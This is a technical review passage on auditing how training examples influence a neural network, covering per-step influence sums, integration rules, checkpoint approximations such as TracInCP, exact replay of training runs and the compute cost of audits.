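Gauss–Legendre rules get even more accuracy from each point by choosing the positions as well as the weights. With m points they are exact for polynomials up to degree 2m − 1, so two points would be enough for the slope of θ⁴. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, use such a rule for the related problem of dividing a prediction among the features of the input. They also average a gradient along a straight line, but between two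 inputs instead of two parameter states. Their network uses only polynomial operations, so they know in advance how many points make the average exact. A network with three of their polynomial blocks needs four points.

Ordinary networks do not have this property, mainly because of kinks. In a network with four layers of weights and ReLUs between them, the slopes of the raw scores are polynomials of degree three as long as no ReLU switches on or off along the line, and two Gauss–Legendre points would be exact. But a large update probably switches many ReLUs, and each switch creates a kink, where the slope jumps. Kinks are harmless in theory, but they make the average harder to compute because a rule designed for smooth curves loses much of its advantage at a jump.

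How much an auditor would gain from a better rule therefore has to be measured. The experiments leave this open because none of them compared two rules on training steps using the same number of gradients for each. Lan and colleagues compared Simpson's rule with a one-point estimate that uses at most half as many gradients. Bell and colleagues compared different numbers of points, as did Eichin and colleagues. Ruscio and colleagues used an adaptive method, which adds points where they are needed.

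In Lan and colleagues' figures for ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 with momentum, the one-point estimate overstated the fall in loss by about 1,190%. If the slope changed evenly within each step, using 100 points, each at the left end of its interval, would reduce this error to about 12%. Simpson's rule reduced it to 0.03% with two gradients per step, plus extra ones wherever it had to halve the intervals. As a rough guess, most of the 100 points that Eichin and colleagues used may be unnecessary unless the halving was very frequent, so an audit might need much less computation.

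### What a close match proves

If the sum agrees with the trained model to four digits, the auditor has good reason to think that no step is missing, that the recomputed gradients and optimizer averages add up to the real updates, and that the integration is accurate enough for the total. A mistake in any of these would normally produce a visible gap.

The match does not confirm that any single example's share is right, because other ways of dividing the change add up to the same total. For example, splitting each step's change equally among the examples in the batch would leave no reconstruction error, and it requires no gradients. The total also does not depend on the path training took. Lan and colleagues note that every path between the same two parameter states gives the same change in loss, so integrating along a straight line from the random start to the finished network would reproduce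 the total just as well.

An auditor can use the right formula and get the right total but the wrong shares. Suppose the output is θ₁² − θ₂² and one step moves both parameters from 1 to 2. The first example moves only θ₁, and the second moves only θ₂. The output stays at 0, and the correct shares are +3 and −3. The one-point estimate uses the slopes at the start of the step, 2 and −2, so it gives shares of +2 and −2. These also add up to 0, so the reconstruction is perfect even though both shares are a third too small.

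Errors can cancel between steps as well. In the ResNet-20 runs, Simpson's rule reduced the error in the total by a factor of about 34,000 compared with the one-point estimate, but it reduced the average error at a single step by a factor of only about 740. The rest of the improvement must come from positive and negative errors offsetting each other, either between steps or between the three runs that Lan and colleagues averaged. A query's total can therefore look much more accurate than the contributions of the individual steps.

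An auditor can detect some of this by checking at a finer level. Measuring the real change in the query's output at each step takes only two passes through the network and no gradients, so comparing it with the estimate at every step, as Lan and colleagues did, takes little compute. Ruscio and colleagues also checked separate parts of the loss on the old task, one for confusion among the old answers and another for probability lost to other words. In a sample of 96 evaluations of single updates in Pythia and SmolLM2, the integral for the total loss passed their numerical checks in 87 cases, but the integral for the confusion part passed in only 81. The confusion part therefore failed in at least six cases where the total passed.

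Bell and colleagues and Eichin and colleagues tested the totals by comparing the model's outputs with the sum. The most direct test of individual examples' shares is to double the number of points and see how far each share moves. Shares that stay the same are accurate, but only for the straight line and the treatment of AdamW's second moment that the auditor chose.

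## What is lost when only some training steps are examined?

The sums that matched a trained model in the previous section included every step of its run. Such an audit needs the parameters from before and after each update, and few developers keep that many copies. One copy of a model with 1.7 billion parameters takes up 6.8 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter, so saving a copy at each of 300,000 steps would take about two petabytes. Auditors of larger models therefore have to work with a selection of steps or checkpoints, which is called step subsampling. They can leave the other steps out of the sum or use each checkpoint to represent the steps around it.

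### Leaving steps out

Omitting a training step removes the whole change in output from that step, f(θₛ₊₁) − f(θₛ), from the sum. Apart from integration error, the reconstruction error is the total of the omitted changes. This total may be small because each change is small or because the changes cancel out.

Eichin and colleagues tested how many training steps they could leave out of the analysis of their MNIST classifier. They extended its training from one pass through the 5,120 images to five, for a total of 100 steps. They ranked the steps by how much each one raised or lowered the loss on a batch of held-out images, then added up the contributions from only the highest-ranked steps. The resulting predictions stayed close to the model's when the sum included the top 60% of steps.

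"Close" here means agreement on the winning digit, so the omitted steps can still account for much of that digit's lead over the others. Eichin and colleagues did not test how omitting steps affects the shares of individual examples, but it probably distorts them more than it does the decisions. Each image took part in five steps, so an image loses much of its credit if most of those steps were in the bottom 40%.

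Examining only 60% of the steps also saves less work than one might expect. To rank the steps, the auditor has to measure the held-out loss at every parameter state in the run, so all the states must be available. At 100 points per step, the reduced audit takes 6,000 query gradients for each query instead of 10,000. But it still needs most of the training examples' gradients, because momentum carries gradients from omitted steps into later ones that the auditor keeps. This classifier used β₁ = 0.7, so 70% of each gradient's weight takes effect after its own step.

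A developer could reduce storage by measuring the held-out loss during training and saving the parameters only around steps that change it a lot. The developer would have to choose a threshold in advance, since the ranking is complete only when the run ends. The held-out loss is also an average, so a step that improves the model on nines but worsens it on fours may hardly change the loss. An auditor who already has a query would do better to rank the steps by how much they change that query's output, which takes no more computation. Eichin and colleagues call their ranking intentionally simple and leave better ones to future work.

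### What momentum hides between checkpoints

Saved checkpoints are usually hundreds or thousands of steps apart. With AdamW, this creates a second problem, because each gradient takes effect over many steps. With β₁ = 0.9, the first moment in a checkpoint late in training gets about 10% of its weight from the latest batch, 65% from the last ten and 99% from the last 44. The first moment is only one number per parameter, so the auditor cannot tell from the checkpoint which examples produced it. A value of 0.5 could come from recent gradients that were all near 0.5, or from large positive and negative ones that nearly cancelled.

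The total effect of the first moment is still measurable, because the checkpoint contains the average itself. Eichin and colleagues therefore enter it in the account as a separate item, as in their single-step method. For the second moment the saved value is enough, since they treat it as a given number. Its history matters only for removal effects, as in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*

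History is also missing on the other side of a checkpoint. An auditor who examines one update sees only the first 10% of its batch's effect, because the rest arrives during steps that the audit skips. Eichin and colleagues propose a correction that uses the geometric fading of old gradients. The auditor multiplies the batch's contribution at its own step by

1 + β₁ + β₁² + … + β₁ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − β₁ⁿ) / (1 − β₁)

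where n is the number of steps over which the effect should count, including the first. With β₁ = 0.9, the factor is about 6.5 for ten steps and approaches 10 for a long gap.

The correction works only if the query's gradient, the learning rate and the second moment hardly change while the old gradient fades. It also uses a constant positive factor, so it gives the delayed effect the same sign as the immediate one. Eichin and colleagues did not apply the correction in their study of the language model EuroLLM, but one of their results raises doubts about it. The first moment's contribution kept changing sign from one checkpoint to the next, so leftover gradients sometimes lowered the loss and sometimes raised it, which a constant positive factor cannot reproduce. If the records are good enough, an auditor can rerun the missing steps instead of relying on the estimate.

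### Simulated updates of EuroLLM

EuroLLM-1.7B is a multilingual model trained on 4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Eichin and colleagues had 37 checkpoints from the first phase of its training but not the original batches. They sampled a new batch with the same composition, 3,072 sequences of 4,096 tokens in 35 languages, and performed one update from each checkpoint. The query was the loss on another batch from the same distribution, and they estimated its average gradient with 100 points per update.

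On average, the new training batch changed this loss by −6.05 × 10⁻⁴. The influence scores reproduced the change with an average error of 4.46 × 10⁻⁸, less than 0.01% of the change itself, and a standard deviation of 3.12 × 10⁻⁸ across checkpoints. This is good evidence that 100 points are enough for a single update of a model this large.

The EuroLLM experiment simulated 37 updates, none of which took place in the historical run, so it is not evidence about that run. In the MNIST experiment, Eichin and colleagues added the contributions of selected real steps to the starting output and compared the total with the finished model's output. For EuroLLM, they compared each simulated update with its own result. This leaves out the thousands of updates between checkpoints, and the sampled sequences may not have been in the training data at all.

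The simulated updates cannot simply replace the missing ones, as a rough calculation shows. Eichin and colleagues place a change in the model's learning near step 60,000, so the first phase was at least that long. If every step had lowered the loss by 6.05 × 10⁻⁴, 60,000 steps would have lowered it by about 36 nats, but a model that guesses uniformly among 100,000 tokens has a loss of only 11.5 nats. Either a few checkpoints with large effects dominate the average, or momentum, weight decay and later batches undo most of the loss reduction from a single batch.

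The study shows how different layers contributed to the model's learning, but not how individual documents did. Eichin and colleagues added up the gradients of the sequences before multiplying the sum by the query's gradient, which saves computation but hides how much each sequence contributed. Until about step 60,000, most of the improvement came from the MLP layers, which process each token separately. After that, more of it came from the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. A finding like this requires only accurate snapshots, so the gaps between checkpoints weaken it less than they would a claim about a particular document.

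Eichin and colleagues report a computing time of about 15 minutes on one Nvidia H100, but their wording could mean 15 minutes per checkpoint or 15 minutes for all 37. Only the first is feasible. Calculating a gradient takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter and token, so the 12.6 million tokens of the training batch require about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ operations. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the usual precision, so the training batch alone takes at least two minutes per checkpoint, or 79 minutes for all 37. At 15 minutes per checkpoint, the study took a little over nine hours. The 100 query gradients had to fit into the same 15 minutes, so the query batch probably had fewer than 200 sequences, far fewer than the training batch.

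### One checkpoint for many steps

The checkpoint version of TracIn, called TracInCP, fills the gaps by assumption. Garima and colleagues assume that training visits every example exactly once between two checkpoints and that the learning rate stays constant in between. They then calculate both gradients at the checkpoint that follows the visit:

TracInCP(example k, query) = Σᵢ ηᵢ × ∇L_query(θᵢ) · ∇Lₖ(θᵢ), summed over the checkpoints i

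This formula doesn't account for when the example was in a batch, or whether it ever was. Garima and colleagues note that it can therefore score an example from outside the training data, as if training had visited it at each checkpoint. They consider this an advantage over the per-step version, since the order of the examples changes from run to run. But the order is part of what happened in the particular run an auditor is examining.

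The choice of checkpoint can greatly change an example's score. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, which is also its output, and trains on a single example with loss ½(θ − 1)² and a learning rate of 0.5. Starting from 0, θ moves to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.9375, so the example's true contribution over four steps is 0.9375. An auditor with only one checkpoint could estimate this total by multiplying the contribution calculated there by four. The estimate would be 2 at the starting point and 0.25 at the checkpoint before the last step.

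| State the auditor uses | θ | Estimated contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 2.0 |
| After step 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| After step 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| After step 3 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| After step 4 | 0.9375 | 0.125 |

The last state gives the worst underestimate, because by then the model has almost fitted the example and its gradient has nearly vanished. This can also change the ranking of examples, because models learn different examples at different times and so their scores don't all shrink equally. Garima and colleagues gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures wrong labels, trained the image classifier ResNet-56 on them, and looked for the mislabelled pictures among those with the largest effect on their own loss. Scores from the 30th pass through the data picked out more mislabelled deer and frogs, while scores from the 150th picked out more trucks.

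Garima and colleagues compared TracInCP's checkpoint scores with per-step scores on a smaller network, an MNIST classifier with 240,000 parameters. They first checked the one-point estimates behind the per-step scores against the actual change in loss at each step for 100 test images, and found a correlation of 0.978. They then used the sums of these estimates as the standard for judging TracInCP. Scores from one checkpoint in the middle of training matched the sums better than scores from the last checkpoint did. Adding checkpoints improved the match, especially when they came from periods when the loss was falling fast.

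In a search for mislabelled digits, the per-step scores did only slightly better than the checkpoint scores. Mislabelled data is relatively easy to find from a few checkpoints, since a wrong label tends to produce large gradients for much of training. The result is weaker evidence about whether TracInCP can rank the ordinary examples behind one prediction.

Garima and colleagues recommend choosing checkpoints where the loss falls steadily, and more of them where it falls faster. They advise against checkpoints from the very beginning of training, when the loss fluctuates, and warn that using only the final model may give noisy results. Later researchers have often ignored this advice to save computation. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) and *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) calculate TracIn scores from only the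 final checkpoint, and *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) uses the last ten. When TracIn does poorly in such comparisons, the choice of checkpoints may be part of the reason. Vary and colleagues also identify this choice as a source of randomness in attribution scores generally.

### FG-Trac

Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026), in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, follow the advice about falling loss more closely. Their system, FG-Trac, records what happens to each training example and adds influence scores from three checkpoints, chosen where the validation loss drops substantially. It uses only the gradients of the network's last layer to save time and storage. It also leaves the learning rates out of the TracInCP formula, so the scores no longer estimate a change in loss. In one demonstration, a participant in a brain-imaging dataset on attention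 deficit disorder receives a net influence of 7,486.968, with no unit or margin of error.

FG-Trac stores a cryptographic fingerprint of its records on a blockchain, which lets an auditor detect later changes to a score but not whether the score was accurate. Chen and colleagues did not compare their scores with a per-step sum. Their evidence of accuracy is a plausibility check on CIFAR-10, in which one picture of a deer had scores between 8.85 and 12.14 for other deer and around −1.6 for pictures of frogs, cats and horses.

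That check is very weak, because the formula produces this pattern almost automatically. Garima and colleagues show that, for a last layer, the dot product of two gradients equals the product of two smaller dot products: one between the layer's inputs for the two pictures, and one between the slopes of their losses with respect to the raw category scores. With the usual loss for classifiers, the slope for a category is its probability, minus 1 if the category is correct. Two deer pictures both have a negative slope for "deer" and positive slopes for everything else, so the dot product of their slopes is always positive. The layer's inputs are normally outputs of ReLUs, which cannot be negative. Two deer pictures therefore get a positive score at any checkpoint.

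Even an untrained network would pass the test. If it gives each of the ten categories a probability of 0.1, the slopes have a dot product of 0.9 for two deer images and −0.1 for a deer image and a frog image. The scores Chen and colleagues report have the same signs and a similar ratio.

### Public checkpoints of Pythia

The most informative test of a checkpoint rule comes from Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*. They studied 18 training runs of the Pythia family of language models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each run has 154 public checkpoints, most of them 1,000 steps apart. Unlike the EuroLLM study, theirs used the real training data. For their main analysis, they sampled 1,000 sequences from the data for each interval between checkpoints, or about one in a thousand for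 a 1,000-step interval.

They did not explain a query's loss. They measured how far each example moved the parameters toward their final values, θ*. If Δₖ is the example's part of the update at step s, its contribution is

Δₖ · (2θ* − θₛ − θₛ₊₁)

and the contributions add up exactly to the fall in the squared distance from θ*. This is a per-step influence sum in which the negative squared distance replaces the model's output. As in the θ² example, the slope at the middle of the step gives the exact average, so the measure needs no supersampling.

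When the states between two checkpoints were not saved, Nishida and colleagues calculate the example's gradient at the earlier checkpoint and use the two checkpoints in place of θₛ and θₛ₊₁. They tested this on the smallest model by rerunning three intervals of 1,000 steps and saving every state. At each step, they scored 100 examples using the saved states and again using only the checkpoints.

| Interval (steps) | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
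|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 0.622 | 0.592 |
| 10,000 to 11,000 | 0.808 | 0.811 |
| 100,000 to 101,000 | 0.950 | 0.947 |

The approximation improves later in training because the parameters move less between checkpoints. In the early interval, a straight-line fit to the approximate scores would explain only about 39% of the variance in the per-step scores. To trace something the model learned early, an auditor would therefore need checkpoints less than 1,000 steps apart. Whether the larger models behave the same way is unknown, because rerunning their intervals would take much more computation.

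Neither column includes the error from simplifying the optimizer. Nishida and colleagues divide each update among examples as if training had used plain gradient descent, although the Pythia models used an adaptive optimizer. They acknowledge that this ignores the optimizer's history. The per-step scores in the test use the same simplification, so the correlations measure only the effect of missing parameter states. Even the correlation of 0.950 does not show how well either score matches an example's part of the real update.

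A rule of this kind would probably do worse on an ordinary query, because both the query's gradient and the training example's gradient would come from the wrong state. In this test, only the training example's gradient does, since the slope of the squared distance follows directly from the parameters. The choice of target can also change the findings. Measured by distance to the final parameters, literary texts mattered relatively more early in training, and scientific and technical texts more later. Nishida and colleagues did not consistently find this shift when they used TracIn-style scores for the loss on particular subjects.

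## What records does an audit need, and can a run be replayed exactly?

An auditor who lacks the parameters from some steps may be able to recompute them through a method called replay. A computer that starts from a saved state and repeats the same operations on the same batches should pass through the same states again. Replay can replace petabytes of saved copies with a few checkpoints and a log of what went into each step. However, the log has to be complete, and the computer has to repeat the arithmetic exactly, which ordinary training software does not do.

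### The necessary records

| Record | What fails in the per-step account without it |
|---|---|
| Training data, in the form the network received them | The gradients ∇Lₖ of the missing examples |
| Order of the data and membership of each batch | The steps at which example k took part and its weight wᵢₖ, so nobody can divide an update among examples |
| Initial parameters | The starting output f(θ₀) and the starting point for replay |
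| Random seeds | The gradients of examples that training altered at random, for instance by cropping a picture |
| Learning-rate schedule and other settings | The coefficients cₛᵢ and the weight-decay term Wₛ |
| Optimizer state at a checkpoint | The divisor √v̂ and the delayed effect of earlier batches |
| Software and hardware details | No term of the formula, but the recomputed parameters drift away from the real ones |

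A record of the training data has to include more than the original files. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter language model so that outsiders could replay the training. Their software joined documents into one long stream and cut it into windows of 4,097 tokens. A window can contain the end of one document and the beginning of another, and the network processes them together. A document's gradient therefore depends on its neighbours, and an auditor with only the original files could not recompute it.

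The settings include rules for unusual situations. When a gradient's norm exceeded 5, the OPEN-1B software skipped five updates. This happened twice, so ten of the run's 80,957 steps did not update the model. An auditor who knew the data order but not this rule would wrongly conclude that those ten batches had updated the model.

A replay that starts in the middle of a run also needs more than the parameters. In *REPLAYAUDIT*, a system for checking fine-tuning, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) save AdamW's two running averages and step counters, the state of the random number generators, and the positions in the learning-rate schedule and the data. They point out that omitting any of these can change the rest of the run even if the saved weights look plausible.

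Apart from the checkpoints and the data, the records can be very small. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) records 32 bytes for every microbatch, the portion of a batch that a GPU processes at once. These bytes contain the random seed, the learning rate, the step number, the microbatch's length, an end-of-batch marker and error-detecting codes. A separate file lists the examples in order. For 1,266 further training steps of Pythia-2.8B, the two files took up 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for one checkpoint with its optimizer state.

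Replaying those steps on a single GPU reproduced all 2.78 billion numbers in the model, and the optimizer state, bit for bit. The replay took 3,192 seconds and the original training 3,183, so the log saves storage but no computation. Abdullah X also notes that a developer has to plan for this before training, because the method cannot reconstruct an unrecorded run.

### Why the same code can give different parameters

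Computers round after nearly every addition, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of its terms. BF16, a 16-bit number format that is common in training, keeps eight significant binary digits. It can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. Take the sum of 256, 1 and 1:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

On the first line, 257 lies halfway between two numbers the format can represent, and the usual rule rounds it to 256 both times. On the second line, the two small numbers are added together first, so rounding doesn't remove them. The 32-bit format has the same problem at 16,777,216 instead of 256.

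A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units and combines their results in an order that depends on the hardware. When many GPUs train one model, they also add their gradients over a network. With Nvidia's standard communication software, the order of this addition depends on the number of GPUs and the method the software selects. Donaghy and colleagues found that adding the same gradients on a single device matched the original result to within about one part in 100 billion, but not bit for bit. Training software usually has a deterministic mode, which makes a calculation repeatable on one machine but not on a different type of GPU.

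Such a small difference can grow because each step starts from the result of the one before. Suppose one parameter differs by δ between two runs. Its gradient then differs by roughly the curvature of the loss times δ, so after a step of plain gradient descent the gap is about

(1 − learning rate × curvature) × δ

The gap shrinks where the loss curves gently upward. It grows where the loss curves downward, or upward so strongly that the learning rate times the curvature exceeds 2. If the gap grew by 1% per step, it would go from one ten-millionth to 1 in about 1,620 steps.

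AdamW can also create a large gap between two runs at the first step, because that step moves every parameter by about the learning rate, however small the gradient. If a parameter's gradient is 0.000001 in one run and rounding makes it −0.000001 in the other, the parameter moves in opposite directions, and its two values then differ by about twice the learning rate.

Ai2, a research institute, reran the early training of its one-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 to get more checkpoints. *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* contains the checkpoints from this second run, which began with the same parameters and saved a copy of the model every 1,000 steps for 37,000 steps. Ai2 warns that they are not identical to the original run because the training environment is non-deterministic. The extra checkpoints are useful for studying early training in general, but an auditor who used them to fill gaps in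 the original run would be explaining a different model. The two runs can be compared at steps 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, where both have checkpoints.

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own outputs, so small numerical differences in how those outputs are generated can also affect training. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a test in which one program generated a 1.7-billion-parameter model's outputs and another trained the model on them. When the two programs used different low-level routines, the model earned a lower reward over 100 steps.

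Accepting any replay that comes close to the recorded parameters is unsafe if the developer may be dishonest. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) point out in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that a trainer can exploit the hardware's errors to forge records that pass such a comparison. An auditor who trusts the developer can probably use an approximate replay. At each checkpoint, the auditor would compare the query's output under the replayed and saved parameters, record the difference in the account as unexplained, and continue from the saved parameters, so that errors could build up only between checkpoints.

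### Replaying OPEN-1B on one device

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn fixed the order of every addition instead. They trained OPEN-1B on 400 billion tokens, using six machines with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs each. They released the training data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the data changes. They also released a program that replays steps on Nvidia GPUs, Apple computers or ordinary processors.

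For most of the run, a batch contained 1,152 sequences, which the software divided into 288 microbatches, six for each GPU. Each GPU added up the gradients from its six microbatches. The eight GPUs in a machine then combined their sums in a fixed order, and the six machines combined theirs in pairs:

((M₁ + M₂) + (M₃ + M₄)) + (M₅ + M₆)

where M₁ is the gradient from the first machine. To replay the step, a single device does the work of the 48 GPUs one after another and adds the results in the same order. It can merge two sums as soon as both are ready, so it never has to hold 48 gradients in memory.

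The software also has to remove other differences between types of hardware. Some chips round once when they multiply and then add, and others round twice. Some replace numbers very close to zero with zero. CPUs and GPUs can give different results for division, so the software multiplies by a fixed reciprocal instead. The order of the data depends only on the random seed and the lists of files, so it stays the same for any number of GPUs.

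The evidence that this works at full scale comes from restarts during the run. Engineering problems split the run into seven segments, and each restart went back to an earlier checkpoint and repeated some steps. Donaghy and colleagues validated the restarts by comparing the hashes of the repeated steps with the original ones. However, they made these comparisons on the cluster and don't report how long a step takes on a single device.

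In their speed measurements, one machine with eight H100s processed 42,100 tokens per second without hashing. At the same speed per GPU, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and 2.4 years for the whole run. To check a step chosen at random, an auditor has to start from the checkpoint before it and replay about 50 steps on average, which would take almost 13 hours.

Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many people to check different parts of the run. About 810 auditors with one H100 each could cover it in roughly two days. The final hash can prove that the training went as declared only after auditors have replayed every step, although Donaghy and colleagues describe it as definitive proof. Until then, poisoned data could have entered the model through an unchecked interval. Auditors also depend on Gensyn's proprietary library for the reproducible arithmetic.

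The checkpoints probably take up about 13 terabytes, at two bytes per parameter for the weights and eight for AdamW's averages. The added training time was a bigger drawback than the storage. OPEN-1B trained for 27.8 days, not counting interruptions. Standard PyTorch software processed 1.136 million tokens per second on the same 48 GPUs, and at that speed the run would have taken about four days. Most of the difference comes from the reproducible arithmetic and communication, which made training about five times slower. Calculating the hashes took another six seconds per step, or 21% of the measured time.

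### Sealed records of fine-tuning

A replay that only needs to work on the same type of hardware takes much less preparation. Xia and colleagues consider a client who pays a provider to fine-tune a model and wants to check that the provider did the work. Their experiments use LoRA, a method that trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, so a checkpoint for a 7-billion-parameter model is only about 61 megabytes.

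For every step, the provider records hashes of the batch and of the training state before and after the update, along with the loss, the length of the update and the learning rate. Each record includes a hash of the previous one. When training ends, the provider seals the records by handing over a final hash. The auditor chooses steps at random only after this, because a provider who knew the choice in advance could do those steps honestly and invent the others. The auditor restores the checkpoint before each chosen step, replays the steps up to it and compares the results with the records.

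Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 training steps in separate tests: 900 each for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 300 for Qwen2.5-14B. Every replayed step matched the original bit for bit. For Qwen2.5-7B, the deterministic calculations added 13% to 50% to the training time, depending on sequence length. Writing the hashes and records added less than 1%.

They also tested the whole procedure on a 100-step run of Qwen2.5-7B with three planted violations: a false loss at step 19, a false update length at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. Training took 363 seconds. The auditor's program drew ten steps, accepted the first seven and rejected step 35, where the recorded update length was 0 and the replayed one was 0.085. It then stopped, after about 145 seconds.

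These times do not mean that verification takes 40% as long as training, because the program replayed only 34 steps, some of them more than once, and never reached step 51. The random draw did not include step 19, so a provider whose only violation was the false loss would have passed. The verifier caught this violation and the skipped update in separate tests that targeted those steps. Checking ten randomly chosen steps out of 200 gives a 5% chance of selecting a single bad step and a 23% chance of selecting at least one of five. Checking every step can take longer than the training time would suggest. When the program checked all 100 steps of a run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it treated each step as a separate target and replayed 395 steps in 766 seconds.

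### True records and measured influence

Replay verifies that the records are true. An influence audit depends on this, because a per-step influence sum calculated from the wrong batches or altered checkpoints would describe a run that never happened. But replay does not measure how much any example influenced the model. If a provider trains on poisoned data and records it accurately, the run still passes the check, because the replay reproduces the harmful updates exactly. Xia and colleagues exclude this kind of poisoning from what their system is meant to detect.

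Even an exact replay doesn't guarantee an exact influence sum, because OPEN-1B stores its parameters in BF16 and rounds them after every update. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, while the highest learning rate in the run was 0.00045. Many updates are probably small enough for rounding to cancel them or nearly double them. The change caused by rounding can't be attributed to any example, so an auditor would have to list it separately, as with weight decay.

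OPEN-1B also rounds the weights in most of its layers to 8-bit integers whenever it calculates an output. The output therefore moves partly in jumps as a weight changes, and an average of slopes misses those jumps. Training gets around this with substitute gradients that ignore the rounding. An auditor who used the same gradients would probably find a reconstruction error that no amount of supersampling removes. The size of this error is unknown because Donaghy and colleagues did not calculate influence.

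### Three levels of access

An outsider who has only the final weights, as with the open models Qwen and DeepSeek, cannot build a per-step influence sum because they lack the starting output, all the intermediate states, and usually much of the training data. They can still calculate a TracIn score for a suspected document from the final parameters, but the score does not show whether the document was in the training data.

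Some developers also publish checkpoints. *OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01* (Nezhurina, Franke and colleagues, 2025) released all the saved intermediate weights, with logs and training code, for models of 130 million to 1.7 billion parameters. If the training data and their order are also available, an outsider can estimate contributions at the checkpoints, with the errors described in the previous section, or rerun the steps in between. Without the saved optimizer state, the first steps of a rerun are inaccurate because AdamW's averages have to build up again from zero. If the state had been kept, new gradients would supply 99% of the second moment's weight after about 90 steps with β₂ = 0.95, as in OPEN-1B, or about 4,600 steps with β₂ = 0.999. By then the rerun's parameters have diverged from the original run's. When the rerun disagrees with the next checkpoint, the outsider cannot tell whether the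 cause is the missing state, rounding or undisclosed data.

With a full replayable record, an outsider can recompute every parameter state, check it against its hash and include every step in the influence sum. The outsider can also change the run and repeat it. Abdullah X replayed training with selected examples at zero weight, and other researchers use replay to compute metagradients. The developer does not have to publish the record. Xia and colleagues assume that the auditor may inspect the checkpoints and batches, and a developer with private or copyrighted data could allow that for one trusted auditor but not for everyone.

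## How do the time and memory of an exact audit compare with training?

An exact audit recomputes the gradients of the training examples, which takes about as long as training. It also computes new gradients for every query, and with more than a few queries these usually take most of the time. Memory use depends mainly on how much detail the auditor keeps.

### Counting gradients

A training step on a batch of B examples computes B gradients. To divide the update among the examples, the auditor needs the same B gradients separately. The auditor also needs the average gradient Qₛ for each query, which takes m gradients if supersampling uses m points per step. For q queries, the cost relative to training is therefore

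cost of audit / cost of training = 1 + mq/B

| Batch size | Points per step | 1 query | 10 queries | 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 100 | 1.4 | 4.9 | 40 |
| 1,152 | 100 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 9.7 |
| 4,000 | 100 | 1.03 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| 256 | 2 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

These figures are calculated, not measured, and they ignore how efficiently a processor does each kind of work. With batches of 256 examples and 100 points per step, the query gradients outnumber the training gradients from the third query on. Larger batches reduce the audit's computation relative to training, because each query needs gradients at m points per step however many examples the step contains. The last row assumes a rule that needs only two new gradients per step, as Simpson's rule does when it never has to halve an interval. If such a rule were accurate enough, a hundred queries would take less computation than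 two training runs.

The 1 in the formula represents work that training has already done. Nautiyal (2026) points out in *Traceprop* that the training loop computes every example's gradient and then throws it away. A developer could keep the gradients, but each one takes up 6.8 gigabytes for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Storing them is therefore practical only with heavy compression, which makes the audit approximate.

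For language models, counting tokens is more accurate because a query is often much shorter than a training sequence. OPEN-1B's 80,957 training steps covered about 98 million sequences of 4,096 tokens and took 27.8 days. If an audit ran on the same machines at the same speed, one full-length query with 100 points per step would bring the total to about 30 days, and a hundred such queries would bring it to 258 days. With a hundred queries of 100 tokens each, the total would be about 33 days.

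### Several outputs

The formula assumes that each query asks about a single number, such as a loss or a margin. The usual method of computing gradients works backward from one number, so separate accounts for ten category scores need ten backward passes at every point. The forward pass, which computes the scores, can serve all ten. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so O outputs multiply the query side by about

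(1 + 2O) / 3

A full account of one prediction multiplies the query side of the audit's computation by 7 when there are ten categories. With batches of 256, 100 points and a hundred queries, the audit then takes about 274 times as much computation as training, instead of 40 times. A language model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. OPEN-1B has 128,256 tokens, so the multiplier would be about 85,500.

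Few auditors need a separate account of each score. An auditor who wants to know why the model preferred one word to another can subtract one word's score from the other's before computing the gradient. Auditing this margin takes no more time or memory than auditing any other single number. Separate accounts are worthwhile only if the auditor doesn't yet know which comparisons matter.

### What the count leaves out

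The formula treats all gradients as equally fast to compute, but a GPU works much faster on many examples at once. The obvious way to get separate gradients is to send the examples through the network one at a time. *BackPACK* (2019) notes that this replaces each multiplication of two matrices with many multiplications of a matrix and a vector, which use the hardware inefficiently. The paper introduced software that processes the whole batch together and extracts the individual gradients before the usual code adds them up. The extra work is small compared with separate passes, because most of the computation goes into sending information through the layers, and the software does that for the whole batch at once.

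If the auditor needs only the length of each example's gradient, the extra work is smaller still. *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations* (2015) shows how to compute the lengths from quantities that an ordinary backward pass already produces. For layers with p units, this adds on the order of 1/p of the work of backpropagation. The length limits how large an example's contribution can be, but the contribution itself also depends on the gradient's direction. An auditor could therefore skip examples whose gradients are too short to matter.

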